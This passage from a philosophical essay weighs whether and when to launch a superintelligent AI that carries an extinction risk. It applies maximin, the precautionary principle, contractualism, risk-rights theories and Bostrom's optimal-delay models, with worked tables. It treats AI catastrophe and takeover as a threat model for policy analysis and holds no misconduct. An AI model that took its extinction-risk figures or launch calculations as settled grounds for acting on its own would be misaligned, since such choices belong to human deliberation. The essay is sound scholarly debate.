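In the variant, maximin clearly favours waiting, even though the risk is only one in a million, because only an immediate launch can end in extinction. In the test case, the risk is as high as one in 20, but maximin gives little guidance because both options can end in extinction and their worst outcomes are nearly the same. The worst outcome of waiting is worse if deaths are what matter, since 620 million people die of other causes before the machine kills 8 billion. The worst outcome of launching now is worse if years of life matter, since everyone dies sooner. Either way, the drop in risk from 5% to 1% makes no difference to the choice.

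Some defenders of precaution prefer minimax regret, in which people compare each option with the best one available in each possible circumstance, then choose the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. The table applies this rule to deaths, again assuming that a successful launch ends ordinary deaths at once.

| The machine would be | Deaths if launched now | Deaths if launched in ten years | Regret |
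|---|---|---|---|
| Safe at both dates | 0 | 0.62 billion | 0.62 billion for waiting |
| Deadly now, safe later | 8 billion | 0.62 billion | 7.38 billion for launching now |
| Deadly at both dates | 8 billion | 8.62 billion | 0.62 billion for waiting |
| Safe now, deadly later | 0 | 8.62 billion | 8.62 billion for waiting |

On the first three rows alone, waiting is clearly better, with a maximum regret of 0.62 billion against 7.38 billion for launching now. Including the fourth row reverses the result. The scenario in that row might happen if engineers spent the decade making the machine more powerful and introduced a new fault. The recommendation depends on whether this scenario is a realistic possibility, however unlikely.

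Sunstein and Steel object more generally that Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. If a precaution is certain to work and requires giving up almost nothing, nobody needs a special principle to recommend it. Sunstein would instead ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much people would lose by avoiding it. He notes that eliminating the worst cases for AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in health and safety. Even so, he thinks strong protective measures are reasonable against a catastrophe of unknown probability when it would be imprudent to wait and learn more.

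### Whether strong precaution forbids everything

The standard objection to the strong version of the precautionary principle, which Sunstein made famous, is that it forbids every option. It rules out launching a superintelligent AI now, because the AI might kill everyone, and it also rules out waiting, because people will die of diseases that the AI might have cured.

Randall replies that most versions of the principle apply only to severe dangers, and that the dangers of acting and not acting are rarely equal. This reply handles trivial cases, but 620 million deaths are severe by any standard. The philosopher Per Sandin suggests that precaution is always relative to a particular danger. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics before surgery is taking a precaution against infection, even if heavy use of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria. Steel rejects this reply, arguing that there is no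 good reason to ignore a plausible harm just because the precaution was against something else.

Steel's own answer is proportionality, which he divides into consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against that precaution. Efficiency means choosing the least costly precaution that passes this test.

The rule "do nothing that could cause extinction" forbids launching now but allows a delay, since ordinary deaths during the delay would not end humanity. It also forbids launching in ten years, because a 1% risk of extinction would remain. The decision-maker would therefore have to wait indefinitely. But if a superintelligence could have stopped an engineered pandemic, waiting indefinitely might also lead to extinction, and the rule would again forbid every option.

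To avoid this, Steel would first choose a safety target and then look for the least demanding standard of evidence that gives consistent results. If the target is an extinction risk of at most 1% from the launch, the decision-maker may launch in ten years but not now. Efficiency then limits the delay, so a ten-year wait would be excessive if two years of testing could reduce the risk to the same 1%.

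Proportionality removes the contradiction, but the recommendation depends heavily on the target. If the target were instead to keep expected deaths below 500 million, launching now would meet it, with 400 million, and waiting would not, with 700 million. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, also proves impossibility results for two plausible versions of the principle. These results illustrate how hard it is to combine precaution with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods, such as accepting a 1% extinction risk to get cures.

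### The value of keeping options open

A separate argument for waiting depends on irreversibility. A government that preserves a rainforest can still cut it down later, but it can't undo the cutting. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that the reversible choice has extra value when people may learn something useful before deciding. This holds even for people who are not risk-averse. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) similarly recommends that regulators pay for an "option" to prevent irreversible harm later.

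In a two-period version of the test case, the machine has a 5% chance of containing a deadly fault. The decision-maker can launch it now, or test it in the first period and launch it in the second. The tests detect 80% of deadly faults, and engineers repair any they find, so testing lowers the risk to 1%. Ordinary deaths continue until the launch.

| Choice | Ordinary deaths before launch | Expected deaths from extinction | Total |
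|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 0 | 400 million | 400 million |
| Wait ten years, learn nothing | 620 million | 400 million | 1,020 million |
| Wait ten years, with tests | 620 million | 80 million | 700 million |
| Wait two years, with the same tests | 124 million | 80 million | 204 million |

Being able to act on test results saves 320 million more lives than waiting without tests. But 170,000 people die each day of the wait. These deaths would outnumber the lives saved if the wait lasted ten years, but would be far fewer if it lasted two. Testing is worth the wait if it takes less than about five years.

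These figures leave out future generations, and counting them would make the option far more valuable. The figures also show that waiting has no option value if nobody learns anything or makes AI safer in the meantime. A moratorium during which safety research also stopped would be the worst choice in the table.

Irreversibility can also be a reason to act sooner, because people who die during the wait can't benefit from a later cure. The option to wait also lasts only until someone else launches. If a rival would launch in the third year, the decision-maker can't get ten years of learning by waiting.

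### Many small risks

The test case has a single launch, but in practice companies release a series of systems, each slightly more capable than the last. In *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, Vredenburgh (2025) argues that this makes the principle unreliable. She is replying to Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who think an accident is more likely than careful reflection to bring about a ban on powerful AI. People who hope for careful reflection often point to European regulators, who use the precautionary principle. Vredenburgh doubts that the principle would require a ban, or even permit one.

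Vredenburgh's reason is that someone must first decide which choices to consider together. Suppose that the principle applies to extinction risks above 1%, and that each of 100 releases adds a risk of 0.05%. No single release comes near the threshold, but together they create a risk of about 4.9%. A regulator who considers all 100 together should be cautious, while one who considers each release separately may have to allow it, because the benefits are large and the added risk is tiny. Vredenburgh finds nothing in the principle that settles which regulator is right, and the short-sighted response to climate change makes her pessimistic about which view politicians will take.

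One remedy would be a risk budget, under which a regulator could cap the total risk over a decade at 1% and count every release against it. After 20 releases, the budget would be nearly used up. But if all 20 had proved harmless, companies would argue that those dangers had passed and the count should start again.

Vredenburgh is also uneasy about relying on accidents. A regulator who deliberately left safety rules weak, hoping that a disaster would win support for a ban, would be using the victims merely as a means. The disaster would also have to be bad enough to cause a ban without being bad enough to end humanity. When a danger builds up slowly, there may be no accident to warn of it. Before the financial crisis, banks that ran short of cash could borrow from other banks, so their problems did not lead to stricter rules. Central banks now run stress tests to find such weaknesses, and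 Vredenburgh thinks societies need similar ways to measure their vulnerability to AI.

### Doubts about the value of intelligence

Most arguments for caution concern machines with the wrong goals. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) argues that general intelligence may itself endanger the species that has it, so even a well-aligned machine could be a threat. Horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million years without general intelligence, while humans have invented several ways to destroy themselves within about 300,000 years. Klotz also notes that mass extinctions do not seem to have spared cleverer animals, and that larger-brained mammals face a greater risk of extinction.

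He infers a duty of caution from this. He does not think it prohibits artificial general intelligence, but he would require developers to show that the risks are manageable, rather than critics to show that they are not. He calls the wording he relies on the principle's "strongest formulation", although it closely resembles the Rio wording, which most philosophers classify as weak.

The evolutionary evidence is thin. Humans are the only example of a generally intelligent species, and the horseshoe crab is a survivor picked from a vast number of unintelligent species that died out. Klotz concedes both problems, and also that only an intelligent species could deflect an asteroid, though he replies that people have so far created comparable dangers faster than they have learned to prevent them. His proposal about the burden of proof is more persuasive and doesn't depend on the evolutionary argument.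 Developers know most about their systems, and they have little incentive to look for dangers if everyone presumes the systems safe. But the proposal lacks a standard of proof. Klotz gives no figure for acceptable risk, so a developer who had reduced the risk to 1% might call it manageable.

### The test case

If the 5% and 1% figures are reliable, the precautionary principle adds little to methods that already use probabilities, such as expected value or Buchak's risk-weighted rule. The principle matters more if the figures are guesses. A version that applies only to catastrophes then favours waiting, because the threat is realistic and the harm could hardly be worse. The recommendation is to use the delay for testing and repairs, and to launch once the machine meets the safety target. The recommendation would change if a rival were about to launch a more dangerous machine, if ten years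 of work would not make the launch safer, or if another catastrophe were likely to end humanity first.

The small-probability variant depends on what counts as a realistic threat. Hopster observes that scholars of the principle all agree that far-fetched fantasies do not justify precautions. A threat can still be plausible without being probable. Even a one-in-a-million threat could qualify, but only if scientists had described a specific way for the machine to kill everyone that fitted what they knew about such systems.

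Proportionality would still favour a mild remedy, such as a few weeks of tests for that specific danger. Sunstein imagines a society that faces up to 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability and spends heavily to eliminate each one. It might have nothing left for dangers that are 90% likely. A ten-year delay for every one-in-a-million risk would be a similar mistake.

The decision-maker should also ask where the one-in-a-million estimate came from. An engineer can calculate a figure like that for an aircraft part after millions of flights, but nobody has launched a superintelligence before. If there is a 1% chance that the real risk is 5%, the overall risk is about 0.05%, which is 500 times the original estimate. Checking the estimate might then be the most useful precaution.

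## Asking whether the risk may be imposed on others

Launching a superintelligent AI could be a good bet for humanity as a whole and still wrong some of the people it endangers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares exposing one person to a 90% chance of death with exposing a hundred people to a 1% chance each. Endangering the one person has the better expected value, because it causes 0.9 deaths on average instead of 1. Many people would still rather spread the danger, because it seems unfair for one person to bear nearly all of it. Their objection is about what someone who creates a risk owes to each person exposed to it.

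### Why a flat right against risk fails

People have a right not to be killed. If they therefore also have a right that nobody raise their risk of being killed, launching now is forbidden, even in the small-probability variant. But driving is forbidden too, because anyone who drives through a town slightly raises the risk of death for everyone who lives there. Each resident could veto everyone else's driving. Philosophers call this the paralysis problem. Robert Nozick raised it in 1974 when he asked how small a chance of violating someone's rights still counts as a violation.

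It is also unclear how a risk that never materialises could wrong anyone. *Risk and Rights* (Steigleder, 2012) sets out an argument by the legal philosopher Stephen Perry. Suppose that a toxin in workplace air makes 25% of the men who breathe it seriously ill. Each man is either susceptible or not. The 25% describes the group, and a man who was never susceptible has lost nothing. By this reasoning, a launch of a superintelligent AI that went well would have harmed nobody. Perry still thinks that creating a risk can wrong people, because they have an interest in others not endangering what matters most to them. This seems right, since someone who plays Russian roulette with a sleeping stranger wrongs her even if the chamber is empty.

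### Thresholds, compensation and fair exchange

One solution is to say that the right covers only risks above some threshold, such as one in 100,000. Nozick found this hard to justify, because people who believe in rights think that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. If a harm that is sure to happen violates rights no matter how small it is, it is odd to set a minimum probability for harms that might not happen.

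The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson distinguished infringing a right from violating it. In Steigleder's example, you may use someone's property without permission if this is necessary to save a life and the owner can survive without it. You infringe the owner's right but do not violate it, though you may owe compensation. On this model, a company may endanger people for a good enough reason if it compensates those it harms. Nozick argued that people who are forbidden to do something risky can be owed compensation too. If a town bans a man with epilepsy from driving, it should make up for his disadvantage, perhaps by helping to pay for taxis. A government that banned a launch might likewise owe compensation to the patients whom the machine would have cured, although money is of little use to someone who is dying.

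*A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* finds serious practical problems with both thresholds and compensation, and concludes that paralysis seems to defeat a right against risk unless someone can say which threshold matters morally. Extinction would also make compensation impossible, since nobody would be left to pay or receive it. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* proposes that it is wrong to impose a risk of harm beyond what people could realistically repair. A launch clearly fails that test. But nobody can repair a death in a car crash either, so a strict version of the rule would forbid driving and bring back the paralysis problem.

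The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggests that everyone has a right not to be put at risk, but that others may override it if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers endanger one another, and in return each gets to drive. The risk from superintelligence is more one-sided, because a few developers can endanger a farmer in Malawi who cannot endanger them in any comparable way.

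Hansson also allows people to exchange different kinds of risks and benefits, so guaranteeing the farmer a share in the cures might make the exchange fair. Whether it works to the farmer's advantage depends on the alternative. A 5% risk in return for an end to most disease may be a good deal compared with never building the machine, but a bad one compared with getting the same cures in ten years at a 1% risk.

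### Ex ante and ex post complaints

Contractualism is one way to test whether an exchange is acceptable to each person. In its simplest version, the decision-maker compares the strongest individual complaint against each option and never adds complaints together. When the outcome is uncertain, the theory also has to specify whether a complaint is about a person's prospects beforehand (ex ante) or the harm that actually results (ex post).

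Frick defends the ex ante reading with a case that Rüger (2018) examines in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves every child but paralyses one of each child's legs. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full recovery and a 0.1% chance of death. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the first vaccine has an expected value of 8 for each child and the second 9.99. Frick would choose the second. About 1,000 children will die, but the doctors can truthfully tell every family that they chose what was best for their child.

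The ex post reading favours the paralysing vaccine, because with the other vaccine some child will almost certainly die, and death is much worse than a paralysed leg. T. M. Scanlon, who developed the modern form of contractualism, originally took the ex post view but changed his mind in response to Frick's argument.

Rüger objects that the ex ante reading makes too much depend on whether anyone knows who the victim is. In Rüger's example, a villain has locked 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one of which is fragile. You must let him either shoot at the fragile box, killing the hostage inside, or shoot at the other 25, disfiguring the hostages inside and lowering each hostage's well-being from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the fragile box, her complaint is by far the strongest, and you should save her.

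If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a one in 26 chance of being in the fragile box. Each hostage's prospects are worth about 9.62 if the villain shoots the person in the fragile box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Ex ante contractualism therefore requires you to let someone die, only because you can't see who it is. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* adds that it is hard to explain, on the ex ante reading, why people harmed by a justified risk are owed compensation.

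The ex post reading has the opposite problem, because it can forbid useful activities that carry a tiny risk of death. *Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran 2025) gives the example of a flight path that saves many passengers time but creates a minute chance that a plane will fall on an island's only inhabitant. Many ex post theorists therefore give less weight to complaints about less likely harms. *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* (Curran 2022) illustrates this with five people, one of whom, nobody knows which, has a 60% chance of developing a fatal disease. The complaint of whoever would die without a vaccine then counts for 60% as much as a complaint about certain death.

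Others look for a middle way. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, would count both the harms that occur and the risks people live under. Bastian Steuwer, in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, would discount a complaint when the risk of harm is objective, but not when the uncertainty comes only from ignorance. On his view, if the 5% only reflects the engineers' ignorance about whether a finished superintelligent machine has a deadly fault, it may not justify any discount.

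### Complaints by age

In the test case, people of different ages have very different complaints. The table uses rounded death rates from recent US life tables and assumes that a successful launch ends ordinary deaths at once. If the launch is delayed, the chance of death includes the risk of ordinary death during the ten-year delay and the 1% extinction risk for those still alive at the end.

| Age now | Chance of dying of other causes within ten years | Chance of death if launched now | Chance of death if the launch waits | Net complaint |
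|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1% | 5% | 2% | 3 points against launching now |
| 40 | 3% | 5% | 4% | 1 point against launching now |
| 60 | 13% | 5% | 14% | 9 points against waiting |
| 80 | 60% | 5% | 60% | 55 points against waiting |

A 20-year-old's main complaint is about the four percentage points of extinction risk that launching now adds, which the small chance of dying during the wait only partly offsets. An 80-year-old has much more to fear from the wait. If the strongest ex ante complaint decides the matter, the decision-maker must launch now.

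This undermines the claim that contractualism obviously forbids gambling with everyone's lives. The objection still holds if cures arrive more slowly, unless they are very slow. If success prevented only half of the ordinary deaths over the decade, the 80-year-old's complaint would still be about 27 points, against 3.5 for the 20-year-old. In the small-probability variant, with immediate cures, even a healthy ten-year-old is more likely to die during the wait than from the launch, so people of every age have better prospects if the launch goes ahead.

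Age is only a rough guide, since a 20-year-old with an incurable cancer may have a stronger complaint against waiting than most 80-year-olds. Such cases also show a serious problem with comparing complaints one at a time. Suppose launching now carried a 50% risk of human extinction. An immediate launch would raise the survival chance of a patient certain to die during the wait by 50 percentage points, and lower a healthy 20-year-old's by 48. The rule would then require the decision-maker to accept that risk to humanity for the sake of one patient.

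Contractualists can avoid this by allowing partial aggregation, which adds up complaints of similar strength but ignores much weaker ones. Billions of complaints of 48 points would then outweigh one complaint of 50. But partial aggregation doesn't rule out a launch in the test case. If a complaint of 3 points is too weak to count against one of 55, the older people's complaints prevail, and they favour launching. If it does count, adding up all the complaints again amounts to comparing expected deaths, which also favours launching now if the cures are immediate.

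A better reply for opponents of launching is that killing people is worse than failing to save them. The machine would kill the 20-year-old, whereas the 80-year-old would die of heart disease or cancer, which the decision-maker did not cause. However, the 20-year-old's complaint would be the stronger one only if the risk of being killed counted more than about seven times as much as the risk of dying from disease. Many people think that killing is much worse than letting die, but few would say how many times worse.

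The ex post reading doesn't clearly forbid launching either. Without discounting, it gives no clear answer, because people may die whichever date the decision-maker chooses. With discounting, the complaints against waiting are stronger. Some people will almost certainly die during the wait, and an immediate launch would have had a 95% chance of saving them. Everyone has a complaint about dying in an early launch, but it is weaker because waiting reduces the chance of extinction by only four percentage points.

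### Preventing catastrophe or helping people now

Contractualism can also weaken the case for spending money to prevent extinction. Curran imagines a philanthropist, Arthur, who can either pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund AI security research. The research would halve a one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophe that would kill all 100 million people in a country, saving 50 lives in expectation. Curran argues that anyone who rejects or tightly limits aggregation must still choose the patients.

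Ex ante, the research lowers each citizen's risk of death by only one in two million. Ex post, it matters that the citizens would all live or die together. If each faced a separate danger, Arthur could expect the research to save about 50 people, and could tell the patients so. Because the catastrophe is all-or-nothing, he is almost certain that the research will save nobody.

Curran argues that partial aggregation does not help the citizens, because their complaints are too weak to count against the patients'. She tests this with Harry, who sees a child choking across a road. He ought to cross despite a tiny chance that a car will kill him, so a complaint about a tiny risk doesn't count against one about a likely death. The result changes for larger risks, since few people would say that Harry must cross if he had a 4% chance of being killed.

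Curran's example also concerns giving aid. Arthur puts nobody in danger by choosing the patients, whereas a company that launches a superintelligence endangers people. Curran accepts that her conclusion may count against limits on aggregation, and suggests that perhaps no theory can both respect those limits and permit people to attend to catastrophic risks. Chappell (2025), in *Only Aggregationists Respect the Separateness of Persons*, rejects the limits. He thinks because each person matters independently, five people being tortured to death is five times as bad as one.

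In Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF*, Bob Fischer and an anonymous co-author reach a conclusion similar to Curran's from the ex ante reading. They imagine Amy, who has a 50% chance of dying within the hour, and 200 other people who each have a 1% chance. Protecting the 200 would save two lives on average, while protecting Amy would save half a life, but they think contractualism probably favours Amy. They argue that it likewise favours malaria nets over work to prevent extinction, because nets make a larger difference to some people's chances of survival.

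They grant that work on AI risk would take priority if the danger were high enough and the work reduced it enough. They cite a common assumption that such work might lower extinction risk by one in 10,000, but the delay in the test case lowers it 400 times as much. Their argument is therefore more relevant to the engineer who can remove only one millionth of the risk than to someone deciding whether to launch.

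### Risking everything

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the leading AI companies are already taking an impermissible gamble. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), he asks readers to imagine sitting in a taxi with two close relatives when a bridge ahead begins to open. Any sane passenger would refuse the driver's offer to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car.

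Häggström sees three differences between the driver and the head of an AI company, and thinks each strengthens the company's duty of restraint. Nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe, vastly more lives are at stake, and the driver, unlike the company head, asks permission. He grants that AI could also do far more good than saving five minutes, but the size of the benefit matters more than his example suggests. If one passenger were having a heart attack and the hospital were across the bridge, that passenger might want to risk the jump. The others could still object, much as the 20-year-old can object to a launch that would probably save the 80-year-old.

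Häggström takes his historical precedent from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Some of its physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them investigated and found this very unlikely, but they ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable". The first test went ahead in July 1945. But the report he cites is dated 1946, so its last sentence is weak evidence of what the project's leaders believed before the test.

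In a 1959 article, the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, one of those leaders, told her he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. Hans Bethe, another of the physicists, denied that this had ever been a real possibility. The physicists could at least base their calculations on well-tested physics. Nobody has a comparable theory of how a superintelligence would behave, so the AI gamble is harder to defend at the same estimated risk.

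### Numerical limits

Regulators in other fields have set numerical limits on the risk of death or serious accidents. The table compares some of them with Compton's figure and with a limit that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed for AI.

| Activity | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| Work in Britain | 1 in 1,000 a year for each worker |
| Industry in Britain | 1 in 10,000 a year for each member of the public |
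| Single industrial accident in Britain killing at least 50 people | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| Damage to a US nuclear reactor's core | About 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Catastrophic failure of an airliner system | About 1 in a billion per flight hour |
| Igniting the atmosphere, according to Compton | About 3 in a million |
| Extinction from AI, according to Aaronson | 2% |

Over ten years, the British limit for members of the public adds up to about 0.1%. Launching now carries 50 times that risk, and launching in ten years carries ten times. This comparison understates how far either launch exceeds the usual standards, because regulators usually demand lower probabilities for accidents that kill many people at once. An accident that kills 50 people with a probability of one in 5,000 a year causes an average of 0.01 deaths a year. Extinction would have to be less likely than one in 800 billion a year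 to meet the same standard.

These limits may be too strict for a technology that could save hundreds of millions of people. Aaronson accepts a much higher extinction risk of 2%, because humanity faces other threats that AI might help it survive. He calls the highest extinction risk that someone would accept for the sake of continued AI development their "Faust parameter". By his standard, the decision-maker may launch in ten years but not now.

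Häggström gives no figure of his own, but says his limit is far below the present risk, which he puts well into double digits. Like Klotz, he would put the burden of proof on developers. He also shares Vredenburgh's worry about risks that add up over many releases. If each release carried Aaronson's 2% risk, humanity would be more likely to be extinct than alive after 35 releases.

### Voting, consultation and shared benefits

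If everyone consented, a numerical limit on the risk would matter less, since people may accept large risks for themselves. But eight billion people will never all agree to a launch. Häggström, drawing on Hansson, notes that giving everyone a veto would block any project that affects many people, while anything less "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". He concludes that the medical concept of informed consent doesn't suit such projects well. He thinks AI companies still need democratic consent, from elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it.

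One reason to want a vote is that AI developers may not share the public's values. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) cites the researcher Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI would be morally superior, and argues that a small group should not gamble with everyone's future. The figure is one person's estimate, but the objection would hold even if developers had ordinary values, because the people they endanger have not authorised the risk.

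A vote could lead to a different decision from contractualism or expected value. More than half of the world's people are under 40, and most of them have slightly better prospects if the launch waits. If everyone voted for the option that gave them the better chance of survival, waiting would probably win, even if launching now would lead to fewer expected deaths because it brought immediate cures. Each person in the older minority would lose far more from the delay than each younger voter gained. Children have the most to lose from extinction but cannot vote. A national election would also leave out most of the people at risk, since even the United States has only about 4% of the world's population.

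A citizens' assembly like the one Landemore and Tang propose could include people from every country and give them time to study the evidence. An assembly of 1,000 people that matched the world's population would have about 20 members aged 80 or over, enough to explain what a delay would mean for them. The assembly could make a decision fairer and better informed, but its members could not consent for anyone else, and people who disagreed with the decision would still bear the risk.

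A share of the benefits would matter more to some people than a vote. The table of complaints assumes that everyone gets the cures, but an 80-year-old in a poor country might never receive them. Launching now would then add four percentage points to her extinction risk without benefiting her, so her complaint would be against launching rather than waiting. Guaranteeing treatment for everyone would remove that unfairness, but it would not answer the complaint of the 20-year-old, who could expect the same cures at a lower risk by waiting.

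## Treating superintelligence as a risky medical treatment

People often accept a serious risk of dying in surgery when the disease would otherwise kill them. Bostrom thinks humanity faces a similar choice about building superintelligence, and he prefers this analogy to Russian roulette, which other writers have used. His example is a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. Without it, the patient will probably survive any given day, but the daily risks add up, so they can expect to live only several more months. The operation could kill them at once or give them many more years in better health.

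The patient's decision depends on how much they dislike risk, how much they value distant years, whether a better surgeon will soon be available, and how much healthier they would feel afterwards. Bostrom gives each of these a number and calculates the best date for launching a superintelligence, counting only people who are alive now.

He measures their lives in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which health economists use to combine the length of a life with its quality. A year in full health counts as one QALY, and a year with an illness that halves the quality of life counts as half a QALY. Suppose a patient expects two more years at half quality, which is one QALY. An operation with a 20% chance of killing them and an 80% chance of giving them ten healthy years is worth eight QALYs on average.

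### Launching now or never

The simplest model compares launching now with never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would permanently give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People would then live another 1,400 years on average, because 1 divided by 0.0007 is roughly 1,400. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when:

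(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever *x* is below about 97%. If success gave people only 60 more years, compared with 40 without superintelligence, the risk would have to be below 33%.

Life might also be better after a launch. If *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after it, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after, launching increases expected QALYs when:

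*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀)

Doubling the quality of life raises the first limit from 97.1% to 98.6%, and the second from 33% to 67%.

These limits apply only if the alternative is never to launch. A patient who would accept a 90% risk rather than go without surgery should still wait a month if waiting would lower the risk to 10%.

### How long to wait

In the next model, safety research lowers the risk by a constant fraction each year. If the risk starts at *p*₀ and falls at a continuous rate *r*, it is *p*₀e<sup>−*rt*</sup> after *t* years. A launch at time *t* gives the average person this many expected years of life:

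*E*(*t*) = (1 − e<sup>−*m*₀*t*</sup>)/*m*₀ + e<sup>−*m*₀*t*</sup>(1 − *p*₀e<sup>−*rt*</sup>)/*m*₁

The first term is the years people live before the launch. The second is the chance of still being alive at the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the life expectancy that follows. The best launch date is:

*t*\* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best date is now. Roughly, waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers the extinction risk by more than a person's chance of dying that year. Bostrom sets that chance at 2.5%, or 1 in 40, to match an average remaining lifespan of 40 years.

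The table gives some of the best delays that Bostrom calculates. (For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, he prints 14.3 years, but his formula gives 31.4, as one of his readers noticed.)

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
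| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

A higher initial risk makes a longer wait worthwhile. Delays should be longest when safety research progresses at an intermediate speed, because waiting achieves little if progress is very slow, and the work is soon done if it is very fast.

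### Discounting, quality and diminishing value

Some people care less about a year of life the further away it is. With a discount rate of 3% a year, the 1,400 years of life that follow a successful launch are worth about 33 years of present life, while the 40 years people already expect are worth about 18. The longer life is then less than twice as good as the one people already expect, rather than 35 times as good. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to about 44%.

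Bostrom also allows for the diminishing value of extra years. Few people would toss a coin to decide whether their remaining life doubles or ends immediately. Drawing on studies of how people value length of life, he assumes that a life's value rises with the number of QALYs to the power of 0.74. Under this assumption, the coin toss is a bad bet, and a life 35 times as long is about 14 times as good.

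The next table adds these factors one at a time, for a risk that falls by 10% a year. At an initial risk of 5%, launching now is the best choice in all four versions.

| Model | Risk now 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| With 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| And life twice as good after launch | Launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
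| And diminishing value | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting and diminishing value lengthen the delay, while a better quality of life shortens it. If quality of life improves enough, discounting can shorten the delay instead, because impatient people don't want to wait for the better life.

Even in the most cautious of these versions, the one with discounting alone, someone who starts with a 50% risk waits 11.3 years and then launches when the chance of killing everyone is still about 15%.

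### Pausing after the machine exists

Bostrom separates the years before anyone can build a superintelligence from a pause between building it and launching it, because a year of safety work may achieve more at one stage than at the other. During the pause, researchers could study the actual machine and use it to help with their work, so he expects rapid safety progress at first and much slower progress later.

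In one scenario, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first 3.6 months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five more years and 2% from then on. The first 1.3 years cut the risk nearly in half. The best pause lasts 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5%, 1.3 years if it starts at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80% or more, and each of these pauses ends just as the risk starts to fall more slowly.

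This can be a reason to develop the machine faster. Suppose it is five years away and safety work during those years would lower a 20% risk by only 5% a year. In Bostrom's calculation, it would be best to get the machine immediately, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The advice to hurry depends on rates of progress that nobody has measured, and on developers pausing once they have the machine. If they are racing each other and don't pause, hurrying only makes the launch come sooner, without reducing its risk. Bostrom thinks one of the more attractive kinds of pause is for a leading company to use up its lead on extra precautions, but he notes that any lead today is only a few months.

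In another version, nobody knows the machine's initial risk, which is equally likely to be any of seven levels between 1% and 99%. Researchers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another 20%, and the machine fails the test with a probability equal to its current risk. The best plan is then to launch after good results and wait after bad ones, rather than set a date in advance. Tests are useful only if a bad result can stop the launch. In the scenario described above, Bostrom finds that tests lengthen the average pause from 3.9 to about 5 years and lower the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In a similar scenario with faster progress, they shorten the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raise the risk.

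Bostrom adds that attempts to pause could backfire. Work might move to secret projects or less cooperative countries, or a temporary ban might become permanent. If computer hardware kept improving during a ban, lifting it could cause a sudden and more dangerous jump in AI capabilities. For such reasons, he says his models do not support any particular policy by themselves.

### Priority to the worse off

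Prioritarians think that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is worse off. Bostrom argues that this view favors a shorter delay before launching superintelligence, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one. Many of the old and ill also won't live long enough for a launch to become safer.

The effect of giving extra weight to the worse off depends on who counts as worse off. If it is the people with the fewest years left, the old get extra weight and the launch should come sooner, whereas if it is the people who have lived the fewest years, the young get extra weight, which favours a later date. Bostrom rejects this second standard. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a drug that would let them live to 50, with only one dose available. He doubts that the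 10-year-old has a stronger claim just because he has lived less.

On what he calls the "full cup" view, living far beyond about 70 adds little to a life. This would lengthen the delay considerably, since the young could lose most of a full life if the launch failed and the old would gain little if it succeeded. He thinks the view appeals to people mainly because old age now brings pain, illness and loneliness, which the cures would remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value staying alive, but it can't show whether a person's thousandth year would be worth as much as their thirtieth.

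### The test case

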